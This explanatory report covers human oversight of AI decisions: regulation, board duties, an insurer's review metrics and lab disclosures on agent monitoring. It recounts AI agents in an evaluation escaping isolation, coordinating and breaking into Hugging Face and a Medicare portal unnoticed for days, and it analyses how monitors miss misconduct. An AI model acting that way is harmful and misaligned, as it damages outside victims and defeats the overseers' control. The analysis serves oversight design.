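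In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The company therefore needs to know which data and which version of the model produced each score.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

A 2025 law replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decision-making, with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. She describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

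Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. By that standard, a check made after a refusal letter has gone out is too late. Helping to design the scoring doesn't count either, because that work was done long before any particular candidate applied.

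In the regulator's example of adequate human involvement, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides on each candidate. The regulator applied the same test when it found that some UK hiring managers were rubber-stamping low scores.

Employers can comply either by ensuring meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or by accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require them to tell candidates about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention and let them contest the result.

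For small claims, the second option may suit the insurer better than a hurried review. If its handlers refuse some claims without opening the file, UK law may already treat those refusals as automated, and the claimants should be getting the safeguards.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is part of draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the responses will inform the final version, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Organisations should check whether the final guidance has been published before relying on the draft's wording.

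### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology for businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. The rules apply to significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The agency dropped insurance from an earlier draft, so the insurer's claims are probably outside these rules as well as the EU AI Act.

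The rules apply when a business uses software's output to make such a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Someone who has that authority but only clicks "approve" does not count, because she has not reviewed and analysed the output.

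A business whose reviewers don't meet all three conditions must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a decision, and usually let them opt out. In some cases, instead of an opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final version is narrower, which gives businesses a strong reason to claim that a person analysed every output. A regulator who doubts the claim would want the same evidence as an internal tester: review times, the documents reviewers opened, and the errors they caught.

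### Guidance for banks in the United States

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. It calls for "effective challenge", in which experts question a model and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to secure changes.

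This is human review of a model rather than a single decision, so it can find faults that each of the insurer's handlers sees only once or twice. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring vendors' products, and documenting recommendations, responses and exceptions.

The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. It would cover a statistical model that scores an application for fraud, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends refusing it.

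The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these newer systems. In November it issued a framework to help its examiners assess them. The framework calls them "super intelligence", which overstates what many of them can do. Its contents list (OCC, 2026) includes controls for a human "in the loop", which usually means a person approves each action, and "on the loop", which usually means a person supervises a system that acts by itself.

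OCC examiners may look for human approval of consequential decisions and for records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

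Banks would still be unwise to ignore it. Reuters reported in October that the three main US bank regulators were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how they could audit the agents' decisions and shut the agents down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). A bank that has kept no records will struggle to answer, even if no rule required them.

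### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to insurers as well as banks, and to every form of AI, so they would cover a Singapore branch of the insurer. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

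Boards and senior managers must set the firm's appetite for AI risk and oversee how the firm manages it, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). They can use an existing committee for this. A firm also remains accountable for AI it buys from others, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a service if it can't bring the risks within its appetite.

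The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory must include approved uses, training data and the people accountable. Risk assessments must consider how much autonomy the AI has, and an inventory that records the level of AI involvement would already contain some of this information. For low-stakes uses such as proofreading emails, a basic policy is enough.

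MAS proposed a 12-month transition in its 2025 draft, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. The final version gives firms two years for some duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* dates the rules on oversight and risk management to 7 October 2027 and those on controls over a system's life cycle to 7 October 2028. A board could therefore be responsible for overseeing AI risk a year before its firm must have controls such as testing. The insurer would do better to run its first seeded tests in 2027, so that the board can use the results in its oversight.

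### What directors must be able to hear about

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Under the test the state's supreme court restated in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

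Directors are liable for either kind of failure only if they acted in bad faith. Those who make an honest but poor attempt at oversight will usually win, and most oversight claims fail.

The claim in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) got past the first stage. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to pass on serious warnings. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes showed no sign that directors heard about them. The company argued that it had to comply with food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that this didn't amount to a board-level system for monitoring safety.

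A board whose company depends on AI decisions likewise needs a scheduled report on those decisions and a rule about which bad news must reach it between meetings. The minutes should show that directors discussed both. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers also have oversight duties, including a duty to report warning signs upwards. The insurer's director of claims operations could therefore be at fault if she kept a 30 per cent catch rate to herself in bad faith.

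Not measuring the catch rate would be a poor way for directors to avoid liability. A written figure is a warning they could later be accused of ignoring, but they can also be liable for having no system at all. Their risk of liability is still small in many cases. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, although the plaintiffs alleged that the responsible committees had not reported to the board on cybersecurity for about two years. The court found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged bad faith, and the company had not broken any law that would have strengthened the claim.

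None of these cases was about AI. The duty is owed to the company and its shareholders, so a claimant whom the insurer wrongly refused couldn't use it to get her money.

### Whether the law should require human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they wrongly assume people can correct an algorithm's errors, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. In Green's view, requiring human oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable and shifts blame from the leaders who adopted the tool to the front-line employee who failed to correct it.

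This could happen at the insurer without bad intentions. Suppose its leaders approved the claims system because they expected the handlers' review to leave only 1 per cent of outcomes wrong, when it actually leaves 4 per cent. Their expectations of human review led them to accept a system they might otherwise have rejected.

Green's claim about what people can do is too strong if it covers every setting. The Allegheny call screeners resisted wrong scores. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans. Radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2 per cent of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, which is roughly 570 correct overrides and 70 mistaken ones. The article adds that the model alone would have missed hundreds of confirmed blood clots.

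The scan study is a good argument for keeping the radiologists, because they removed far more errors than they added. It doesn't give the share of the tool's errors they caught, which would be almost all if the tool was wrong on 600 scans but fewer than 30 per cent if it was wrong on 2,000. Requiring proof of near-perfect oversight might mean overlooking the radiologists' net benefit.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. One advantage is that accountability extends to decisions that no person reviews. An executive who answers for all 100,000 of the insurer's claims has a reason to audit the 44,000 that its AI pays alone,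 which a rule about handlers doesn't cover. She can also choose an automatic limit where it would work better than a tired reviewer.

But accountability depends on somebody finding the errors. The insurer wrongly refused an estimated 1,250 claims in the quarter, and appeals revealed only 300 of them. An executive who sees only the appeals would answer for less than a quarter of those errors. The Robodebt case showed that even a clearly responsible person may escape blame when others control what information reaches him.

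Even if reviewers catch few errors, there is also a case for keeping a requirement for human review, because a person can listen to facts that the system never received, such as a claimant's account of why a document is missing. The law could require this review only on request, which would cost less than reviewing every decision. But claimants appealed only 500 of the insurer's 10,000 refusals, so most people who needed a review would probably never ask for one.

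The requirement also gives regulators something to enforce. UK law distinguishes a real human decision from a token one, so the ICO could tell employers that their rejections were automated. If the law had required only an accountable executive, it would not have mattered legally that the hiring manager only glanced at a low score.

A legal right to override an AI system is less useful if the system makes correcting it difficult. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them under the EU AI Act. She says the model determines what counts as a normal correction, and a user whose correction doesn't fit can only start over. She also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors grading OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company could therefore name a competent reviewer in good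 faith and still have one AI checking another, because the reviewer may hand the work to AI.

Green's alternative would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. For a private company, a supervisor or the board would have to take the public's place, and both have less reason to refuse.

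Reviewing 100 seeded claims would take the insurer's handlers only about 20 hours, plus the time to prepare the claims. But a trial before launch can overstate how many errors handlers will catch, because they may be more alert than they will be during a backlog six months later, and a model update can make errors harder to catch. Regulators would also have to choose a pass mark. A fair one would be based on the share of final decisions that are wrong, compared with the share before the organisation used AI. A fixed catch rate would be a bad pass mark because catching half the errors of a very accurate system may leave customers better off than catching most errors of a poor one.

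The human oversight requirement seems worth keeping for decisions that can seriously hurt someone, provided that regulators stop accepting a job title and a training record as proof of compliance. An accountable executive should answer for the test results as well as the policy. A supervisor could begin by asking the executive when the last seeded test was run, which model version it covered, and what the company changed as a result.

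## What AI developers report about their own agents

AI developers probably delegate more of their work to AI than most of their customers do, so they are a useful test of how much an organisation can know about its agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publicly reported figures on the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

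### How much of the work Claude leads

The first figure comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and four of its levels compare with the insurer's levels as follows.

| Epoch AI's level | What AI does | Closest level of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | None |
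| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | No single match, because the person may approve each step or only the result |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | Acts while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole job, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution | Acts with no person assigned |

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's measured research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. None of the measured work was at AL5. Mint reports that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. This figure includes the 26 per cent that Claude led, so collaboration alone accounts for at least 64 per cent. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents the two figures as if they were separate.

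The index rates work rather than decisions, and an organisation's leaders need to know about both. A researcher might let Claude lead a week of tedious data cleaning but choose which model to train next herself. Claude's share of the consequential decisions could therefore be well below 26 per cent. It could also be above 26 per cent if people delegate decisions and do the routine work themselves.

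Anthropic produced the ratings by examining internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and having its own models judge them. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

If the rater recognised all the work that Claude led but wrongly put 10 per cent of everything else in the same category, the true share would be about 18 per cent. The February figure is evidence against an error that large, because the same rater would have put at least 10 per cent of February's work in that category too. This comparison is valid only if the same model rated both months and the records were similar. If agents had begun writing longer accounts of their own work by August, they might have looked more in charge than they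 were.

Even if every piece of work is rated correctly, Claude's share can rise without anyone handing over work. If people led 100 pieces of research in February and the same 100 in August, but in August Claude also led 35 small experiments that nobody would previously have had time for, its share would rise from zero to 26 per cent. As with the insurer's claims, the company would have to compare the same kinds of work in both months to find out how much people had delegated.

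Other records could provide a check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the R&D budget goes on capital. If Claude has taken over work that people used to lead, their time records should show them doing less of it.

### From a billion decisions to fifty cases

Anthropic's oversight figures cover two monitoring systems. One checks every agent action before it takes effect, and the other later examines transcripts, which record what the agents did. The right-hand column is calculated from the published figures.

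| Stage | Anthropic's figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at any one time | About 30,000, on the most-used internal platform | |
| Agent decisions analysed in August | More than 1 billion | About 226 million a week |
| Decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000 | About 4,800 a week |
| Transcripts flagged for more automated review | About 100,000 a week | |
| Cases sent to people | About 50 a week | 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts |

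The monitoring system therefore sends people roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. The insurer's claims involve a million logged actions a quarter, so at that rate its staff would receive less than one case a year. If each of Anthropic's 50 cases took an hour to examine, the work would require little more than one full-time employee.

A ratio this low isn't necessarily a failing. Many agent decisions are presumably trivial, such as which file to open, and no company could have people check a billion of them. Employees also see what their own agents produce and may correct mistakes themselves. The 50 cases leave out any such corrections because they include only what reaches people through the monitoring system.

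The figures may also cover different sets of activity. Business Today reports that the second system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or only two to five of the weekly decisions per transcript. That seems low for agents doing research and engineering, so either most transcripts are short fragments or the two systems don't monitor the same work. The ratios between stages are therefore rough.

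Readers cannot tell from the blocking rate or the number of cases how much misconduct the monitors catch. At a rate of one in 47,000, the monitors blocked about 21,300 decisions in August. If they should have blocked 100,000, they caught at most 21 per cent of them. If they should have blocked only 20,000, at least 1,300 of the blocks were false alarms. The published rate would be the same in both cases, and a fall next month would be as hard to interpret as a fall in the insurer's override rate.

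The same problem affects the cases that reach people. People never see about 99,950 of the transcripts flagged each week, and some of those may have deserved review. If Anthropic had people read a random 300 of them and found nothing serious, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were serious. About 1,000 serious cases a week could still be missed, 20 times the number of cases that people now see. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 50 were missed, people would have to read about 6,000 transcripts and find nothing serious. Seeded tests would measure the catch rate for chosen kinds of misconduct with less reading.

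The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has sections on evaluations of the offline monitoring system and on the limitations of its monitoring. Readers could interpret the 1 in 47,000 figure if Anthropic published a catch rate from such an evaluation beside it.

Anthropic's statement that all agent actions pass through a monitor also needs regular testing, because a safeguard can stop running, or never start, without anyone noticing. The same Risk Report disclosed such a gap in a different safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Anthropic could test its statement about the monitor by sampling actions from the agents' own logs and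 checking that each one appears in the monitor's log.

The third measurement, of computing power, is less informative about oversight. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Ghaffary describes this computing power as going to safety monitoring, but safety work is a broader category, so the percentages don't show how much Anthropic uses to watch its agents.

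### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's claims, with increasing access. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of an earlier Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated R&D (METR, 2026). One weakness was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

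METR published its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and agents' spending. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though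 companies give it access to models and free use of them.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4.

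METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

The findings on people's role are broadly consistent with the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. However, METR was measuring speed, and people who direct all of the research can still miss many of their agents' mistakes.

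The assessment also shows how far staff estimates can differ from a company's results. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

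Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that in a few cases Anthropic also withheld relevant data from METR itself.

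McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. These are real drawbacks to publishing the details, but without them readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations. METR has criticised Anthropic in other reviews despite depending on the company for access, which is some reason to trust its judgement.

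METR's second November report criticised how Anthropic had described its own speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had seen. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator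 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close Anthropic might be to a threshold it had set for itself. Under its safety policy, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, personally thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish has promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stands.

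The documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### OpenAI's disclosures and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and its recent models below 0.8. OpenAI published these scores because it decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the advantage the information gives competitors. Anthropic judged a similar trade-off differently in November, but it was protecting an explanation of what drives its progress, which could be more useful to a rival than a set of scores.

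thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text. It also describes models, not what agents do with them. OpenAI's board could know the perplexity of every model to three decimal places and have no idea how many consequential decisions its agents made last week.

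A September figure from OpenAI is more relevant to oversight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the company's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 per cent, which is a share of all measured R&D work. It also excludes unsuccessful tasks, and an intervention could be anything from answering a question to rescuing the project.

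OpenAI could not have learned from any of these measures that its agents had attacked another company in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

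OpenAI therefore learned of its own role nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had made it public. METR later counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR could count them only because records survived, so the company's problem was probably that nobody had recognised what the records meant in time.

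OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published theirs, so readers could compare the company's account with two outside accounts. Ghaffary reports that in early September OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after discovering the attack. By then, a review of past agent runs had also found the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

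A company could make part of this reporting routine by publishing, for every serious incident, how long it took to learn what its agents had done and who noticed first. In the Hugging Face incident, it took nine days, and the victim noticed first. A blocking rate counts only what the monitor stopped, so it can look excellent even when the monitor misses the worst incidents. Detection times would at least include the incidents that somebody found later.

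### Evaluators inside the company

Companies are unlikely to publish every unflattering figure, so outsiders need a way to check for themselves. In July, METR set out the questions an independent investigation of an AI incident should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the R&D Automation Index.

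These evaluators are separate from METR's November assessment, which McCandlish says began well before the plan. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect different terms to govern METR's future work with the company. The plan might fill a gap in the present arrangements, which depend on someone choosing to request a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so when thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the August edition.

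Embedded evaluators could answer questions that the published figures leave open. They could rate a few hundred pieces of work by hand and compare the results with Claude's ratings. They could also add transcripts containing known misconduct to the real ones, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many of the added cases reached a person.

Outside evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access. METR saw far more in November than in October, but Anthropic also redacted far more of what METR wrote. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions would hardly apply to a monitor's catch rate, which would give competitors almost no help in training models faster. The company might still want to delay publishing a poor result until it had fixed the monitor, since attackers could exploit a known weakness. A fixed publication deadline would allow time for repairs without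 letting the company withhold the result indefinitely.

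## Reporting to leaders and keeping the figures accurate

The insurer now has most of the figures its board needs, but they are spread across a register, a payment log, test results and a list of concerns. Directors need them on one page. Each figure should have a limit, a person accountable for the result, and an action the board agreed in advance. Without an agreed action, directors tend to respond to a bad figure only by asking for more figures.

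### The insurer's one-page report

This is the page for the fourth quarter, with invented limits and actions.

| Measure | Fourth quarter | Limit | Owner | Action past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims that AI pays alone | 40,000 of 80,000 (50%; first quarter 50%) | 55% | Head of small claims | Find the cause within a week |
| Large claims that AI pays alone | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%; first quarter 10%) | 15% | Head of large claims | Find the cause within two days; reverse any change of settings that nobody approved |
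| Review time | 8,000 hours available; 11,200 needed | Hours available must cover hours needed | Director of claims operations | Add hours, or review fewer small claims and report the rest as decided by AI |
| AI errors that handlers catch | 30% (95% interval 22–40%) | At least 70% | Director of claims operations | Give every large claim a full review; test again within a month |
| Wrong refusals | About 1,250 of 10,000 (12.5%; interval 10–16%) | 5% | Director of claims operations | Switch off the AI's recommendations for the worst type of claim; re-examine past refusals of that type |
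| Staff concerns | 30 raised, 18 decided, 1 changed the system | None undecided after two working days | Chief risk officer | Large claims: recommendations go off for that type. Small claims: the concern goes to the director's manager |
| Appeals | 500 made, 300 won, none changed the system | Three wins with the same cause | Chief risk officer | Send the cause to the director as a concern |

Only the line for small claims is within its limit, so the page should also recommend what the board should deal with first. Refusals are the most urgent, because about 910 people are probably still waiting for money the insurer owes them. The missing 3,200 hours of review time come next, because they probably explain part of the low catch rate.

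The limit for the catch rate depends on how much harm the board will accept. Suppose it will accept wrong outcomes in 2 per cent of the 56,000 claims that handlers decide, or 1,120 claims. Handlers turn about 280 correct recommendations into mistakes, so they can miss only 840 of the AI's errors. The AI makes about 2,800 errors, so handlers have to catch 1,960 of them, or 70 per cent. If a better model made only 1,680 errors, a catch rate of 50 per cent would be enough. The insurer should therefore recalculate the limit whenever the AI's error rate changes.

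The whole interval for the catch rate is below 70 per cent, so handlers have clearly missed the limit. If the interval had run from 62 to 78 per cent, the test wouldn't have shown whether they met it, and the director would have needed to run a larger one before reporting a pass.

For large claims, the agreed action is to find out why AI's share doubled, since it may have doubled only because there were fewer storm claims. A rule that automatically sent every large claim to a handler would have added 800 hours of work to a team already short of time, in response to a change that the weather may have caused.

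Below the table, the insurer should print the size of each sample: 100 seeded errors for the catch rate and 400 unappealed refusals for the figure on wrong refusals. It should also list what it doesn't know, such as how often handlers use chatbots on their own phones.

### What boards should see and what they measure now

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes what a board needs in order to oversee AI. COSO is a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies that publishes a framework for internal control. The guidance covers only generative AI, though COSO says its principles often apply to other kinds of AI.

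COSO wants boards to know how AI is used and what risks it brings. One way is to set up a committee of legal, compliance, IT and risk staff that tells the board what it needs to know. The committee receives regular reports on adoption, risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses. Those who oversee AI should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and order corrections. The insurer's page doesn't cover incidents or changes, so it needs one line for serious incidents and another for every new model version or changed threshold.

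COSO's sample metrics are weaker than its principles. They include override rates and the share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, but not the catch rate. COSO does recommend separate reviews of how well people operate the controls, and a seeded test would be a good way to do one.

Surveys suggest that boards discuss AI more than they measure it. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* from NACD, an American association for company directors, more than 62 per cent of respondents said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. In a table from that survey in NACD's *Governance Surveys*, 22.6 per cent of 146 respondents reported an audit of where the company uses AI, and 6.16 per cent (nine respondents) reported having metrics for management's reports.

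Consultancies report similar gaps. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) reports a survey in which 93 per cent of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, but only 7 per cent had embedded it consistently across their organisation. While 92 per cent of IT leaders were highly confident in their ability to override AI outputs, only 23 per cent were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. The article gives no sample size. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 5 per cent of respondents thought they were leading the way on AI and decision-making.

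The consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects surveyed 772 directors and executives in 2026, and 26 per cent said their board discusses AI at every meeting. According to Content Engine's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, the share was 63 per cent in organisations reporting high returns on AI and 13 per cent in those reporting low returns. Regular discussion may improve returns, but organisations with high returns also have more reason to discuss AI. PwC, Deloitte and Protiviti all sell advice on AI, so they benefit when leaders believe their organisations are behind.

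### Why the figures are hard to collect

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list obstacles to monitoring AI that is already in use. Their work for NIST, the US government's standards institute, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. It focuses on generative AI and does not measure how common each obstacle is.

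The insurer would recognise several of these obstacles. When an organisation expands its use of AI quickly, the people who check it can't keep up. Different systems keep separate logs, so it is hard to follow one case from start to finish. The correct answers needed to check the AI's output often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The insurer got round this last problem with its blind re-review.

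Workshop participants also described high costs, a shortage of qualified staff, and employees who use AI through personal accounts even when they have an approved tool. They expected most users, except unhappy ones, to ignore automatic feedback surveys. Some didn't know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly.

Comments about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. If so, an organisation that wants to test its reviewers will find less published guidance than it needs.

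### The record behind each decision

Most of the figures on the insurer's page depend on a decision log, which has one entry for each decision. This entry is for a water-damage claim where the handler overrode the AI.

| What to log | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI version and settings | Version 4.2; automatic payment above a score of 95 | Whether an update or a new threshold caused a change |
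| AI output | Refuse; score 71; "gradual wear" | What the handler accepted or rejected |
| What the reviewer saw | The recommendation, score and reasons; opened the photographs and the plumber's report | Whether she had evidence besides the AI's output |
| Action | Handler 17 changed the refusal to a payment of $3,200 | The override rate and the decision mix |
| Reason | The plumber found a burst joint | Whether several errors have the same cause |
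| Time | AI output 9.02; file opened 10.14; decision 10.27; payment 10.31 | Whether the review came before the payment, and how long it took |

The claims system, the fraud tool and the payment system should all use the same claim number so the insurer can join their records. For language models with a significant impact, COSO also recommends logging the prompts, the standing instructions, the model's settings and any plugins it used.

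Many systems might ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI. This makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, and a tired handler may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid typing. The insurer could let handlers choose the reason from a short list, and also ask for a reason on a random sample of acceptances.

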